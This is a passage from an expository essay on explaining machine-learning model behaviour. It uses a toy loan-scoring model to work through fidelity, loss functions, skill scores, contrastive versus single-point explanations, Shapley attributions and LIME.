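# Single-point and contrastive explanations of model behaviour, and how to score them

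## What an explanation of a model's behaviour claims and how it can be checked

An explanation of a machine-learning model's behaviour is information that helps people understand what the model outputs and why. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the mathematical measures that researchers apply to explanations, reports that regulators see explanations as a way to audit models for safety and fairness, and that companies hope to use them to find patterns in their data. An explanation may be a formula, a short list of rules, a ranking of the parts of an input that mattered most, or a few sentences that a language model writes about its own answer. Any of these can be wrong. One way to check an explanation is to have someone use it to predict what the model will do, then run the model and compare. The prediction may be about the output at a single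 input or about how the outputs at two inputs differ.

### Models and their outputs

A model is a function f: it takes an input x and returns an output f(x). A loan model with two yes-or-no inputs is small enough to write out in full:

f = 20 + 10 × (missed payment) + 40 × (low income)

Each bracket equals 1 when the description fits the applicant and 0 when it does not, and a higher score means a riskier loan. Four applicants cover every possible case. Applicant a has a high income and no missed payment, and scores 20. Applicant b has a high income and a missed payment, and scores 30. Applicant c has a low income and no missed payment, and scores 60. Applicant d has a low income and a missed payment, and scores 70. Anyone can check every number in this toy model by hand, but a real lender's model might have hundreds of inputs and no formula that anyone could read, which is why people want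 explanations of it.

The loan score is a real number, but other models return other kinds of output, and which penalties for a wrong prediction make sense depends on the kind. *A Formal Approach to Explainability* (Wolf, Galanti and Hazan, 2019) distinguishes models that choose between two classes, models that choose among more than two, and models that return a real number. A lender's model that only approves or refuses is a two-class model. Many classifiers also return a probability, such as 0.3 that the applicant will default.

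Language models need one more step, since the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) therefore warns against treating a single run as definitive evidence about an explanation. A researcher can instead use a rate as the output. If the model refuses to answer in 7 of 100 runs of a prompt x, the researcher records f(x) = 0.07. The model is then an ordinary function from prompts to numbers, but the recorded rate is only an estimate. If the true refusal rate is 7%, another hundred runs could easily produce 5 refusals or 9, and no explanation could predict this sampling variation.

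### Explanations as predictions

Subhash and colleagues define an explanation as "the information provided from the model to the user". This definition covers nearly everything in the field, but it leaves open what would make an explanation false. A narrower definition settles this by requiring that the information let a reader predict the model's outputs. Researchers call this reader, which may be a person or another model, the simulator.

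A simple formula or decision tree gives a prediction for any input, and any simulator that applies it correctly gets the same answer. Feature attributions, which list how much each part of the input contributed to the output, do not yield a prediction by themselves. A reader who knows only that low income counts for 40 points and a missed payment for 10 cannot work out applicant c's score, because the list omits the starting value of 20. Subhash and colleagues describe a common workaround, which is to keep the features marked as important, reset the others to some baseline value, and run the original model on the result. The prediction then comes partly from the model itself, so a correct prediction is weaker evidence of what a reader would have learned from the list.

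*Self-CTRL* (2026), a paper on training language models to explain themselves consistently, separates explanations with an exact meaning, such as programs, from natural-language ones. A fixed procedure can score a program, but a natural-language explanation may need a language model to interpret and judge it. The paper also allows an explanation to specify a probability distribution over what the model might do, which suits a model whose answers vary from run to run.

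Wolf and colleagues formalise the predictive idea. They call a method of generating explanations valid if some function can recover the model's output from the explanation with an average penalty below a small fixed number. But in their framework the method receives the model's output as an input, so an explanation that merely repeats the output passes with a penalty of zero. For example, a reader can recover the 60 from "The model gave applicant c a 60" but learns nothing from it about the model's outputs for other applicants.

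Later test procedures avoid this problem by asking about inputs whose outputs the simulator has not seen. In *ConSim* (2025), a framework for testing explanations on people or language models, the simulator reads a task description and a general explanation, studies some examples with the model's outputs, and then guesses the outputs on new examples. The new examples come without explanations, which would leak the answer. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) show the simulator the model's answer and explanation for one input and ask what the model will answer on a related one. In their example, a model assesses two patients for heart disease and changes its answer, though the patients differ only in age. An explanation of the first answer would help the simulator predict the change if it mentioned age, but not otherwise.

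### Fidelity, internal steps and persuasiveness

Fidelity is how closely the predictions drawn from an explanation match the model's actual outputs, even when those outputs are wrong. For example, if the loan model wrongly rates a reliable borrower at 70, the right prediction is 70.

The literature uses the word more loosely. Subhash and colleagues apply "fidelity" and "faithfulness" both to the match between outputs and to how well an explanation captures the model's decision-making process. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation faithful when it helps an observer predict the model. But an explanation can match a model's outputs without describing its process. A programmer could build the loan model as the formula above or as a table of four stored scores, and the outputs would be identical. The formula, offered as an explanation, would predict both versions perfectly but describe the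 internal steps of only one. Herrewijnen and colleagues discuss an assumption behind many tests of faithfulness, which they take from Jacovi and Goldberg, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The two versions of the loan model contradict this assumption because they make the same predictions by different steps.

Conversely, a complete printout of a neural network's weights describes its steps exactly, but no person could predict anything from it. Whether fidelity is enough depends on what the reader wants. A loan officer who wants to know what score the next applicant will get needs only accurate predictions. An auditor who suspects that the model behaves differently on untested cases has reason to care about the internal steps, because an explanation that matches the model's outputs on tested inputs is not guaranteed to match them elsewhere.

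Herrewijnen and colleagues use "plausibility" for a separate property, which is how convincing an explanation appears or how close it is to human reasoning. Researchers usually measure it by asking people for ratings or by comparing the explanation with one that a person wrote, and neither procedure involves running the model on a new input. A false explanation can therefore do well. The claim that scores start at 20, that a missed payment adds 40 points and that low income adds 10 sounds about as sensible as the truth, but it puts applicant b at 60 when the model's score is 30. Plausibility also depends on who is judging, since technical vocabulary may convince a lay reader when a doctor would notice the flawed reasoning. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found language models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. They leave predictive tests out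 of their discussion because they consider such tests to be rooted in faithfulness and plausibility. The stored table is a reason to treat predictive tests separately, since there the predictions can be perfect while the account of the internal steps is false.

### Loss functions

Measuring fidelity requires a loss function, a rule that turns a prediction and the actual result into a penalty. Write p for the prediction and y for the model's actual output f(x). Four losses cover most cases:

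- Squared error: (p − y)²
- Absolute error: |p − y|
- Zero-one loss: 0 if p = y, and 1 otherwise
- Log loss: −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the prediction gave to the actual output

Squared and absolute error suit numerical outputs. If a reader predicts 50 for applicant c, whose score is 60, the absolute error is 10 and the squared error is 100. A prediction of 40 doubles the absolute error to 20 and quadruples the squared error to 400, so the choice of measure depends partly on how much worse a large error is than a small one.

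Zero-one loss suits predictions of classes. Its average is the share of wrong predictions, or one minus the accuracy. It would be a poor choice for the loan score, because a prediction of 59 for applicant c would receive the same loss as a prediction of 0.

Log loss applies when the simulator states probabilities. If the simulator gives a probability of 0.9 to a refusal and the language model refuses, the loss is about 0.11 with natural logarithms; if the model answers instead, the loss is about 2.30. The loss is infinite if the simulator gives probability zero to something that then happens. Among the standard scores for yes-or-no outcomes that *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) lists, only the logarithmic score is unbounded. Squared error also works for probabilities, with y equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and is then called the Brier score. In the refusal example,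 the Brier score is 0.01 if the model refuses and 0.81 if it answers.

Some papers reverse these formulas so that higher is better. For example, *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* writes the Brier score as 1 − (p − y)². In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) say that "loss function" would be the right name for any score where smaller is better, but that they cannot change the convention.

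A single prediction may be right by luck, so evaluators average the loss over a set of n inputs:

L = (1/n) × (loss on input 1 + loss on input 2 + … + loss on input n)

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) starts from this average for forecasts of any quantity. Subhash and colleagues give the same expression for explanations and add that it isn't specific to them, since it only compares two functions. A lower average loss means higher fidelity.

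The result depends on which inputs go into the average. An explanation that is right about high-income applicants and wrong about low-income ones gets a perfect result if the evaluator tests only a and b. Mayne and colleagues hold that the validity of any test like theirs depends on which related inputs are chosen. The choice of loss also matters. Gneiting warns that such averages can lead to "grossly misguided inferences" unless the evaluator matches the loss to the forecasting task.

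### Skill scores

An average squared error of 100 is hard to interpret alone. It may be excellent for a model whose outputs range over thousands and poor for one whose outputs barely move. A skill score puts the loss in proportion by comparing it with L₀, the loss of some simple baseline on the same inputs:

skill = 1 − L / L₀

Zero means the explanation did as well as the baseline, one means perfect prediction, and a negative value means the baseline did better. The idea comes from weather forecasting. The Bureau of Meteorology's *Australian Water Information Dictionary* gives the general form as (model score − reference score) / (perfect score − reference score). A perfect forecast has a loss of 0, so this becomes (L − L₀) / (0 − L₀), or 1 − L / L₀.

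Baselines vary with the subject. The World Meteorological Organization mentions random chance and persistence, the forecast that the latest observations will continue. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) uses the long-run frequency of the event. If an event happens on 20% of days, a forecaster who always forecasts a probability of 0.2 has an average squared error of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Measured against that baseline, a forecaster with an average squared error of 0.08 has a skill of 0.5.

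A baseline for explanations must also account for the simulator's own knowledge. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language-model simulators a description of a classification task and the names of the classes, with no explanation and no examples of the model's outputs. On several datasets the simulators still predicted more than 70% of the outputs correctly. The model had got half of the test cases wrong, so always choosing the true class would have scored 50%, and scoring 70% required correctly predicting at least 40% of the model's wrong answers. If an explanation then raises the simulator's accuracy to 72%, most of that accuracy does not come from the explanation.

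Mayne and colleagues build the comparison into their measure. Their baseline is the same simulator without the explanation, and their "normalized simulatability gain" divides the improvement in accuracy by the largest improvement possible:

(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Accuracy is one minus the error rate, so this measure equals 1 − (error with the explanation / error without it), which is a skill score under zero-one loss. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the error rate falls from 30% to 20% and the skill score is one third. When the simulator is already very accurate without the explanation, the denominator is small and, as the paper notes, the measure becomes noisy.

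Dividing by a fixed L₀ never changes the order of two explanations tested on the same inputs, because the skill score falls whenever L rises. Dividing case by case before averaging is riskier because it weights cases differently. *Kairosis* (2024), a paper on combining probability forecasts, points out that such skill scores do not in general guarantee that forecasters score best by reporting the probabilities they believe.

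### Two explanations of the loan model

Suppose that two people each offer a formula as an explanation of the loan model:

- Explanation A: 30 + 10 × (missed payment) + 40 × (low income)
- Explanation B: 26 − 2 × (missed payment) + 40 × (low income)

Both are formulas, so every reader who can do the arithmetic gets the same predictions from them, and the simulator's own knowledge does not affect those predictions.

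| Applicant | Income | Missed payment | Model's output f | Prediction from A | Prediction from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | high | no | 20 | 30 | 26 |
| b | high | yes | 30 | 40 | 24 |
| c | low | no | 60 | 70 | 66 |
| d | low | yes | 70 | 80 | 64 |

Explanation A has the right weight for each feature, but its starting value is 10 points too high. Explanation B's starting value of 26 is closer to the correct one, but in it a missed payment lowers the risk score by 2 points, whereas in the model it raises the score by 10.

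## Statements about one input and comparisons between two

Explanation A of the loan model overstates applicant b's score by 10 points but correctly puts b 10 points above applicant a. Explanation B is closer to b's score but wrongly puts b below a. The more accurate explanation therefore depends on whether the reader wants to know b's score or how it compares with a's.

### Two kinds of claim

A single-point claim gives the model's output at one input:

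f(x) = y

A single-point explanation states the model's output at one input at a time, or lets a reader predict it. "Applicant c scores 60" is a single-point claim. A single-point explanation can cover many inputs, as the loan formula does, if the reader can get an output for each one separately.

A contrastive claim gives the difference between the outputs at two inputs:

f(x) − f(x′) = d

Here d is the size of the difference (not applicant d), and x′ is the reference input with which the reader compares x. If x is c and x′ is a, the difference is 40. Swapping them makes it −40. From here on, a contrastive explanation is a statement of how the model's outputs at two inputs differ. For example, "Low income adds 40 points" applies to both c compared with a and d compared with b.

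People who explain things in words seldom give an exact number, so two weaker forms are common:

- f(x) > f(x′): the output is higher at x than at x′
- f(x) ≠ f(x′): the output changes between the two inputs

A reader told that "a missed payment makes a loan riskier" can infer that applicant d scores higher than c, but not by how much. If told only that "payment history matters", the reader can infer at most that the two scores differ. When the outputs are unordered classes, such as "cat" and "dog", a change has no direction or size, so only the claim that the output changes makes sense. In a two-class model, a reader who knows the output at x′ and that it changes also knows the output at x. With three or more classes, the reader would still need to learn which class the model switches to.

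Two single-point claims always yield a contrastive claim by subtraction. A contrastive claim alone does not determine either output, since "low income adds 40 points" would remain true if a programmer added 100 to every score. But if one output is known, the contrastive claim gives the other. The heart-disease test by Mayne and colleagues relies on this. The simulator already has the model's answer for one patient, so the explanation only needs to help it work out what changes for the other patient.

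Differences that come from a single set of predicted scores also have to add up. The gap between d and a equals the gap between d and c plus the gap between c and a, or 50 = 10 + 40. Someone who writes contrastive claims without first predicting the scores can break this rule. If an explanation puts c 40 points above a, d 10 points above c and d 60 points above a, no set of scores could make all three claims true, and a reader can reject the explanation without running the model.

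### Two possible outputs at one input

Researchers more often use the word "contrastive" for a comparison of two possible outputs for the same input. Suppose the lender refuses anyone who scores above 65, which rules out only applicant d. Someone who asks "Why did the model refuse d rather than approve d?" wants an output contrast. Refusal is the fact, and approval is the foil, the alternative the questioner compares with the actual output. This question involves one applicant and a foil that never happened, whereas "Why did the model refuse d when it approved c?" involves two applicants and two outcomes that both happened.

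*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta et al., 2021) studies contrasts between the outputs of text classifiers. In one example, a classifier assigns the label "dentist" to the biography of a doctor whose specialties include oral surgery. Which evidence is useful depends on the foil, since the name of a medical centre helps to tell a dentist from an accountant but hardly helps to tell a dentist from a surgeon.

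Their method applies to classifiers that encode the text as a vector h and score each class by the dot product of h and that class's weight vector w. Such a classifier scores the fact above the foil exactly when (w_fact − w_foil) · h is greater than zero. The part of h at right angles to w_fact − w_foil adds the same amount to both scores, so Jacovi and colleagues discard it and keep the rest. They then remove a feature and measure the drop in p_fact / (p_fact + p_foil), the fact's share of the two classes' combined probability.

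Jacovi and colleagues applied this to a model that decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Earlier work had found that such models lean towards "entailment" when every content word of the second sentence also appears in the first. When they removed the information about this overlap, entailment's share fell by 0.433 with "neutral" as the foil and by only 0.006 with "contradiction" as the foil. The model used the overlap to choose entailment over neutral, but hardly used it to choose entailment over contradiction.

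A single number can express an output contrast at one input. If a classifier gives refusal a probability of 0.7 and approval 0.3, the gap g(x) is 0.4, and "g(x) = 0.4" is a single-point claim about g. The overlap experiment also compared shares similar to g before and after removing a feature, which is a contrast between two versions of an input. The two senses of "contrastive" are therefore independent, and one study can involve both.

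### Philosophical accounts of contrast

Philosophers worked on contrasts long before machine learning researchers adopted the term. Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that every why-question has the form "Why P in contrast to the other members of X?", where X is a set of alternatives called the contrast class. According to Miller's *Contrastive explanation* (2021), van Fraassen held that the questioner takes P to be true and the other members of X to be false. If someone asks why applicant d scores 70, the contrast class could be {60, 70} or {20, 30, 60, 70}, and a good answer for one may not be enough for the other.

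Peter Lipton's 1990 paper, also called *Contrastive Explanation*, proposed the difference condition. Under this condition, a good answer to "Why P rather than Q?" names a cause of P that had no counterpart among the events that led to Q not happening. Miller illustrates it with a program that classifies arthropods. Bees and flies both have six legs and five eyes, but a bee has a stinger and four wings, while a fly has two wings and no stinger. If the program labels an image "bee", the six legs are among the causes, but only the stinger and the wings explain why it chose "bee" rather than "fly". Similarly, low income helps to explain why applicant d scores 70, but not why d scores more than c, who also has a low income.

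Lipton points out in *Making a Difference* that the fact and the foil often do not exclude each other, even though "rather than" suggests that they do. One can ask why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis, a complication of syphilis, though both men could have had it. A good answer is that only Smith had untreated syphilis. Lipton uses the case against two rival accounts of contrastive explanation. The first is to explain the fact and then note that it ruled out the foil, but Smith's illness did not protect Jones. The second, from David Lewis, is to cite a cause of the fact that would not have caused the foil. Smith's syphilis would pass this test even if Jones also had syphilis, because it could not have made Jones ill, but it would then not explain the difference between them. An explainer therefore has to check the facts about both men.

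Lipton thinks that Jones is usually a stand-in for a Smith who stayed healthy. The questioner wants to know what would have been different about Smith in that case, and the comparison with Jones holds fixed whatever the two men share. The ideal experiment would compare Smith with himself, which nobody can do. A researcher can easily make this kind of comparison with a model by changing one entry in applicant d's record and running the model again. Counterfactual explanations rely on this when they search for a changed input that produces a different output.

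Van Bouwel and Weber (2002), whose scheme Miller adopts, sort explanatory questions into four types. The loan model gives an example of each.

| Type | General form | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | Why does object a have property P? | Why does applicant d score 70? |
| P-contrast | Why does a have P rather than Q? | Why does d score 70 rather than 30? |
| O-contrast | Why does a have P while b has Q? | Why does d score 70 while c scores 60? |
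| T-contrast | Why does a have P at one time and Q at another? | Why did an applicant score 60 in March and 70 in June? |

A P-contrast is between outputs, and an O-contrast is between inputs. A T-contrast is also between inputs if the applicant's record changed between March and June. If the lender retrained the model instead, the contrast is between two functions at the same input.

Miller turns these types into two formal kinds of question. He represents a situation as a causal model with particular input values. A counterfactual question, "Why P rather than Q?", concerns one situation, in which P happened and Q did not. A bi-factual question, "Why P here but Q there?", concerns two situations, one where P happened and one where Q happened, and P and Q may be the same. For example, under the lender's cut-off of 65 the model approves both a and c, and someone who knows that c has a low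 income may reasonably ask why. The matching contrastive claim is that the difference between the two decisions is zero.

These accounts concern the causes an explainer should cite, while a contrastive claim gives the difference itself. The two are connected because a simulator can use the causes to predict part of the difference. The causal answer "Because d missed a payment and c did not" satisfies Lipton's condition, and a reader can predict from it that the scores differ and probably which is higher, but not that they differ by 10 points.

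### "Contrastive" in machine learning

Contrastive explanations in machine learning mostly compare two outputs for one input. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) classify methods that highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier. Given a single photograph, a pointwise map shows why the classifier chose husky, while a contrastive map shows why it chose husky and not shih-tzu. To test a contrastive map, they black out the pixels it ranks highest, from the top 10% up to the top 90%, and track the gap between the two class probabilities. If the map is good, removing these pixels shifts the model towards shih-tzu. "Pointwise" in this taxonomy means that no second class is involved, so a pointwise explanation could still involve a second input.

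Comparisons between inputs are rarer. Miller wrote in 2021 that he knew of no work on bi-factual questions, although clinicians in one study had asked to see past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis. At least one earlier paper, *Explanations of Black-Box Model Predictions by Contextual Importance and Utility* (Anjomshoae, Främling and Najjar, 2019), had compared a Volkswagen Passat, chosen as an example, with an average car and an expensive one, and found that the Passat's advantage over both was its price. The paper also uses "contrastive" for comparisons between classes, in this case iris species.

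The method behind that comparison, Contextual Importance and Utility (CIU), assigns each feature two numbers. Importance is the share of the model's output range that changing the feature could cover, and utility is where the feature's current value falls within that share, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. *Contextual Importance and Utility in Python* (Främling, 2024) compares two inputs by multiplying the importance by the difference between their utilities. For the loan model, a missed payment can move the score by 10 points out of a range of 50, so its importance is 0.2. Its utility is 1 for applicant d and 0 for c. The product is 0.2, or 10 points of the 50-point range, which is the true difference. Income contributes nothing because d and c have the same income.

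Främling's own example is a model that values one house at $740,222 and another at $568,000. An explanation can show the largest gaps for groups of features, and the more expensive house's basement comes out about 14% better. Främling concedes that a reader may wonder what 14% of a basement means. The conversion into points works for the loan model because its features add up, but in a model where features interact, a feature's importance depends on the rest of the input. Främling also insists that explaining one house and then the other is not a contrastive explanation, because a contrastive explanation has to bring out the differences. His objection concerns only what the reader is shown, since a reader could still subtract one predicted price from the other.

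*Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) defines contrastive explanation in formal logic, starting from two instances, such as two people with similar backgrounds and different credit-risk levels. The explanation has three parts: a condition that holds for one instance, a corresponding condition for the other, and a context that both share. Each condition, together with the context, must guarantee the outcome for its instance. The three parts must have the smallest possible total length, and among explanations of that length, the shared context must be as long as possible. For the refusal of applicant d and the approval of applicant c, the context is low income, and the conditions are "missed a payment" for d and "missed no payment" for c.

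Geibinger and colleagues define a separate problem for output contrasts, in which the solver is given only one instance and may choose the other. If the lender asks only why the model refused d rather than approving d, the definition allows two equally short answers. The model would have approved d if d had not missed the payment, and also if d's income had been high. Naming applicant c as the reference input determines which answer applies.

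### Feature attributions

Feature attributions are a hard case for the distinction, because they look like single-point explanations. A lender who asks why applicant d scored 70 may receive one number for each feature and no mention of anyone else. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, define additive attributions as numbers φ₁, φ₂, …, φ_M, one for each of M features, that satisfy

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

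where φ₀ is a reference output, typically the model's average output or its output at some baseline input. Subtracting φ₀ from both sides shows that the features' numbers add up to f(x) − φ₀. They divide up a difference.

Shapley values are one way to divide it. They come from the theory of cooperative games, where players who earn a payoff together must split it. Each player's share is the amount by which the payoff rises when that player joins, averaged over every order in which the players could join. For a model, the features are the players. Given a reference input r, the payoff of a set S of features is

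v(S) = f(x, with every feature outside S set to its value in r) − f(r)

Here d is the explained applicant and a is the reference. Adding the missed payment to a raises the score from 20 to 30, and then adding low income raises it to 70. In the other order, low income raises the score from 20 to 60, and the missed payment raises it to 70. The missed payment contributes 10 points and low income 40 in both orders, so these are the Shapley values. They add up to 50, the difference between the scores of d and a.

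Many methods use a set of reference inputs instead of one. Merrick and Taly prove that the resulting attributions are the average of the attributions computed against each reference input separately. With all four applicants as equally weighted references, applicant d's attributions are as follows.

| Reference applicant | Reference score | Missed payment | Low income | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
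| a | 20 | +10 | +40 | +50 |
| b | 30 | 0 | +40 | +40 |
| c | 60 | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| d | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 45 | +5 | +20 | +25 |

The missed payment is worth 5 points compared with the average score of 45, and 10 points compared with applicant a. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who doesn't know the reference can easily misuse them. Someone who takes the +5 as the effect of a missed payment will predict that d would have scored 65 without one, but that applicant would be identical to c, who scores 60. No two applicants in the example differ by 5 points or by 20. Adding the reference output turns either list into a single-point explanation of d's score, since 45 + 25 and 20 + 50 both equal 70.

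The choice of reference can change an explanation. Merrick and Taly examined a model that predicts whether Lending Club borrowers will default. It gave one high-income applicant a score of 0.28, which meant rejection. With all applications as the reference, the attributions for credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio all rounded to 0.00. With only accepted applications as the reference, they were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. An applicant who wants to know what separated them from accepted applicants would get the wrong answer from the first set of attributions.

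Attributions can also cancel out when they are averaged. When a model of hourly bicycle rentals predicted 210 rentals, the time of day had an average attribution of 3 rentals, but it had the largest attribution of any feature in more than 60% of the comparisons with individual reference inputs. The average was small because some of those attributions were positive and others negative.

When features interact, an individual attribution may match no contrast, even with a single reference. Another of Merrick and Taly's models recommends an applicant to a moving company only if the applicant is male and a good lifter. A man who is a good lifter scores 1, and the reference applicant, a woman who is not, scores 0, so each feature has a Shapley value of 0.5. But changing either of the man's features alone lowers his score by 1, and changing either of the woman's features alone does not change hers.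 Only the sum of the attributions is a contrastive claim that anyone can check by running the model on two inputs.

Not all Shapley methods compare the input with fixed references. The original formulation of SHAP, a popular attribution method, fills in missing features with values typical of people who share the known ones. Merrick and Taly tried it on a hiring model that selects men and ignores lifting ability, using data in which every good lifter was male. Lifting ability received an attribution of 0.05, the same as being male, because anyone who lifted well was certain to be a man. This attribution partly reflects the data and could mislead a reader about how the model responds when lifting ability changes.

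Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, divide up a difference by moving in a straight line from a reference input r to x. At each point on the way, the method takes the rate at which the output changes with feature i. It averages these rates and multiplies the average by the total change in the feature:

IG_i = (x_i − r_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂x_i at r + t(x − r)] dt

For a smooth model, these attributions add up to f(x) − f(r). If the loan model's features could take any value between 0 and 1, the rates would be 10 and 40 everywhere, so the attributions for d compared with a would again be +10 and +40. Elisha and colleagues classify integrated gradients as pointwise, which is correct in their terms because the method needs no second class. However, it does need a second input, which for images is often completely black.

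### Whether every why-question hides a contrast

A list of numbers about one applicant can depend on an unstated reference, and perhaps every answer to a why-question does too. Gijsbers (2018), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, calls this view contrastivism. Its supporters argue mainly from examples. Van Fraassen, crediting Bengt Hansson, asks why Adam ate the apple. Hunger explains why he ate it rather than throwing it away, but not why he chose it over the other fruit. In Alan Garfinkel's example, the bank robber Willie Sutton told a priest that he robbed banks because that was where the money was. This explained why he robbed banks rather than shops, but the priest wanted to know why he robbed at all. Contrastivists conclude that a plain why-question has no definite answer until someone specifies the contrast.

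Some philosophers try to reduce contrastive questions to plain ones. Temple and Carroll hold that explaining why P rather than Q means explaining P and explaining why Q did not happen. Ruben holds that one must also show how P and the absence of Q are related, for example that P prevented Q. Strevens combines an explanation of P with a model of how Q would most likely have come about. On all of these accounts, explaining the contrast includes explaining P.

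Lipton replied that a contrast can be easier to explain than the plain fact. He went to see the play *Jumpers* on a night when *Candide* was also on. His taste for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went out. Likewise, someone who knows only that a missed payment adds 10 points can explain why applicant d scores 10 more than c, but not why d scores 70. Carroll answered that the taste for contemporary plays does explain the visit to *Jumpers*. Gijsbers finds this implausible, because someone can prefer one option to another and still dislike both. He thinks that Hitchcock's version of the reduction survives, in which explaining why P rather than Q means explaining P while assuming that one of the two happened. Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, doubts that an explanation with that assumption is still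 non-contrastive.

Contrastivism also faces direct objections. Markwick, following Humphreys, argues that someone may want to know why a copper sample burned green without wondering why it didn't burn yellow. A contrastivist can rephrase the question as "why green rather than not green?", but Gijsbers considers this an ad hoc move to save the theory. Strevens objects that the rephrased question requires an explanation of why "not green" failed to happen, which the original did not. This objection is weaker than it looks, because "not green" failing to happen is the same thing as the flame being green.

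As a compromise, Gijsbers proposes treating contrastive explanations as parts of one complete explanation that would cover every possible contrast. He accepts that nobody ever gives this complete explanation. Shan replies that this leaves no actual examples of non-contrastive explanation, and questions whether the distinction between contrastive and non-contrastive explanation is still useful.

A claim about a model can concern a single input, whether or not contrastivists are right that every why-question has an implicit foil. "Applicant d scores 70" states what the model outputs, and anyone can check it with a single run and no foil. Even if contrastivism is right, the foil need not be a second input. Gijsbers restricts the debate to alternatives that exclude each other, such as Jones falling ill and Jones staying healthy, and treats comparisons between Jones and Smith as a different matter.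 Similarly, a lender who asks why d scored 70, and silently means "rather than 30", has a foil in mind but has not picked out another applicant. Testing a claim about f(x) − f(x′) requires choosing that second input, x′.

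## Loss functions for single-point explanations

The loss for a single-point explanation compares the model's output f(x) with g(x), the output that a reader predicts from the explanation. The average loss over a chosen set of inputs is

L = Σ π(x) × loss(g(x), f(x)) / Σ π(x)

where π(x) is the weight that the evaluator gives to input x. With equal weights, this is the plain average used so far, which Subhash and colleagues trace back to work by Craven and Shavlik in 1995.

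### Scores over a whole data set

The simplest choice is to weight every input in a data set equally. For the loan model, the data set is the four applicants. The table shows each prediction minus the model's score, and includes a baseline that always predicts the mean score of 45.

| Applicant | Model's score | Error of A | Error of B | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 20 | +10 | +6 | +25 |
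| b | 30 | +10 | −6 | +15 |
| c | 60 | +10 | +6 | −15 |
| d | 70 | +10 | −6 | −25 |
| Mean squared error | | 100 | 36 | 425 |
| Skill score | | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0 |

Explanation B wins clearly, although the order reverses when the two have to predict differences between applicants.

Statisticians call this particular skill score R-squared:

R² = 1 − Σ (f(x) − g(x))² / Σ (f(x) − m)²

Here m is the model's mean output on the test inputs. R-squared is a common score for global surrogates, which are simple models fitted to a complex model's outputs over a whole data set. It can be negative, although people often describe it as the share of the variance that the surrogate explains. If the evaluator tests only the high-income applicants a and b, the mean is 25, and always predicting the mean gives a squared error of 25. Explanation A then has an R-squared of −3 and explanation B has −0.44, although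 their errors on these applicants are the same as before. The model's scores vary less among high-income applicants, so always predicting the mean is harder to beat.

Some people also use the name R-squared for the squared correlation between predictions and outputs. The two measures are equal for a linear surrogate with a starting value, fitted by least squares and scored on the same data. They can differ for other explanations. A's squared correlation is 1 because its predictions rise and fall exactly with the model's scores, even though every prediction is 10 points too high.

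For classifiers, the usual score is agreement, the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the model choose the same class. Subhash and colleagues suggest using false positive and false negative rates when one kind of mistake matters more than the other. For decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules, they describe a measure that counts the inputs where the rules give a different class from the model. This count tends to grow with the size of the data set.

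Agreement and squared error can rank explanations differently. With the lender's cut-off of 65, the model refuses only d. A's predictions of 30, 40, 70 and 80 imply refusals for c and d, so A gets three of the four decisions right. B's errors are smaller, but its predictions of 26, 24, 66 and 64 imply a refusal for c and an approval for d, so B gets only two right. A reader who always predicted approval would get three right, so under zero-one loss A has a skill score of 0 and B has a score of −1.

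### LIME

A short formula might match a complex model near one input even if it can't match the model everywhere. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a widely used method based on this idea, Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME). "Model-agnostic" means that LIME only needs to query the model and makes no assumptions about how it works.

LIME begins by describing the input x as a list of parts that a person can recognise, such as the words in a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. Each part is either present (1) or absent (0). The method then has four steps:

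1. Create altered versions of x by removing randomly chosen parts. For an image, this means greying out patches.
2. Run the model on each altered version z and record f(z).
3. Give each version a weight that shrinks with its distance from x.
4. Fit a linear model g with at most K non-zero weights to the recorded outputs, by weighted squared error.

The weights from the last step are the explanation. For a classifier, f(z) is usually the probability of one class, and LIME explains each class separately.

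Ribeiro and colleagues write the general objective as

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

where G is the set of allowed explanations and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. In their version, Ω(g) is infinite if g uses more than K parts and zero otherwise. The loss and the weights are

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here z′ is the list of ones and zeros that describes z, D is a distance, and σ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. Finding the best K parts exactly is intractable, so LIME first selects K of them with Lasso, a regression method that pushes most coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

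Suppose that a lender uses LIME to explain applicant d's score of 70 with one feature and a starting value. Removing low income, the missed payment or both turns d into b, c or a. If D² is the number of changed features and σ is set so that one change halves the weight, d has a weight of 1, b and c have 0.5 each, and a has 0.25. Low income affects the score more, so LIME keeps it. The best prediction for low-income applicants is the weighted average of d's and c's scores, (70 + 0.5 × 60) / 1.5 = 66.7. The same calculation for b and a gives 26.7, so the explanation is

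26.7 + 40 × (low income)

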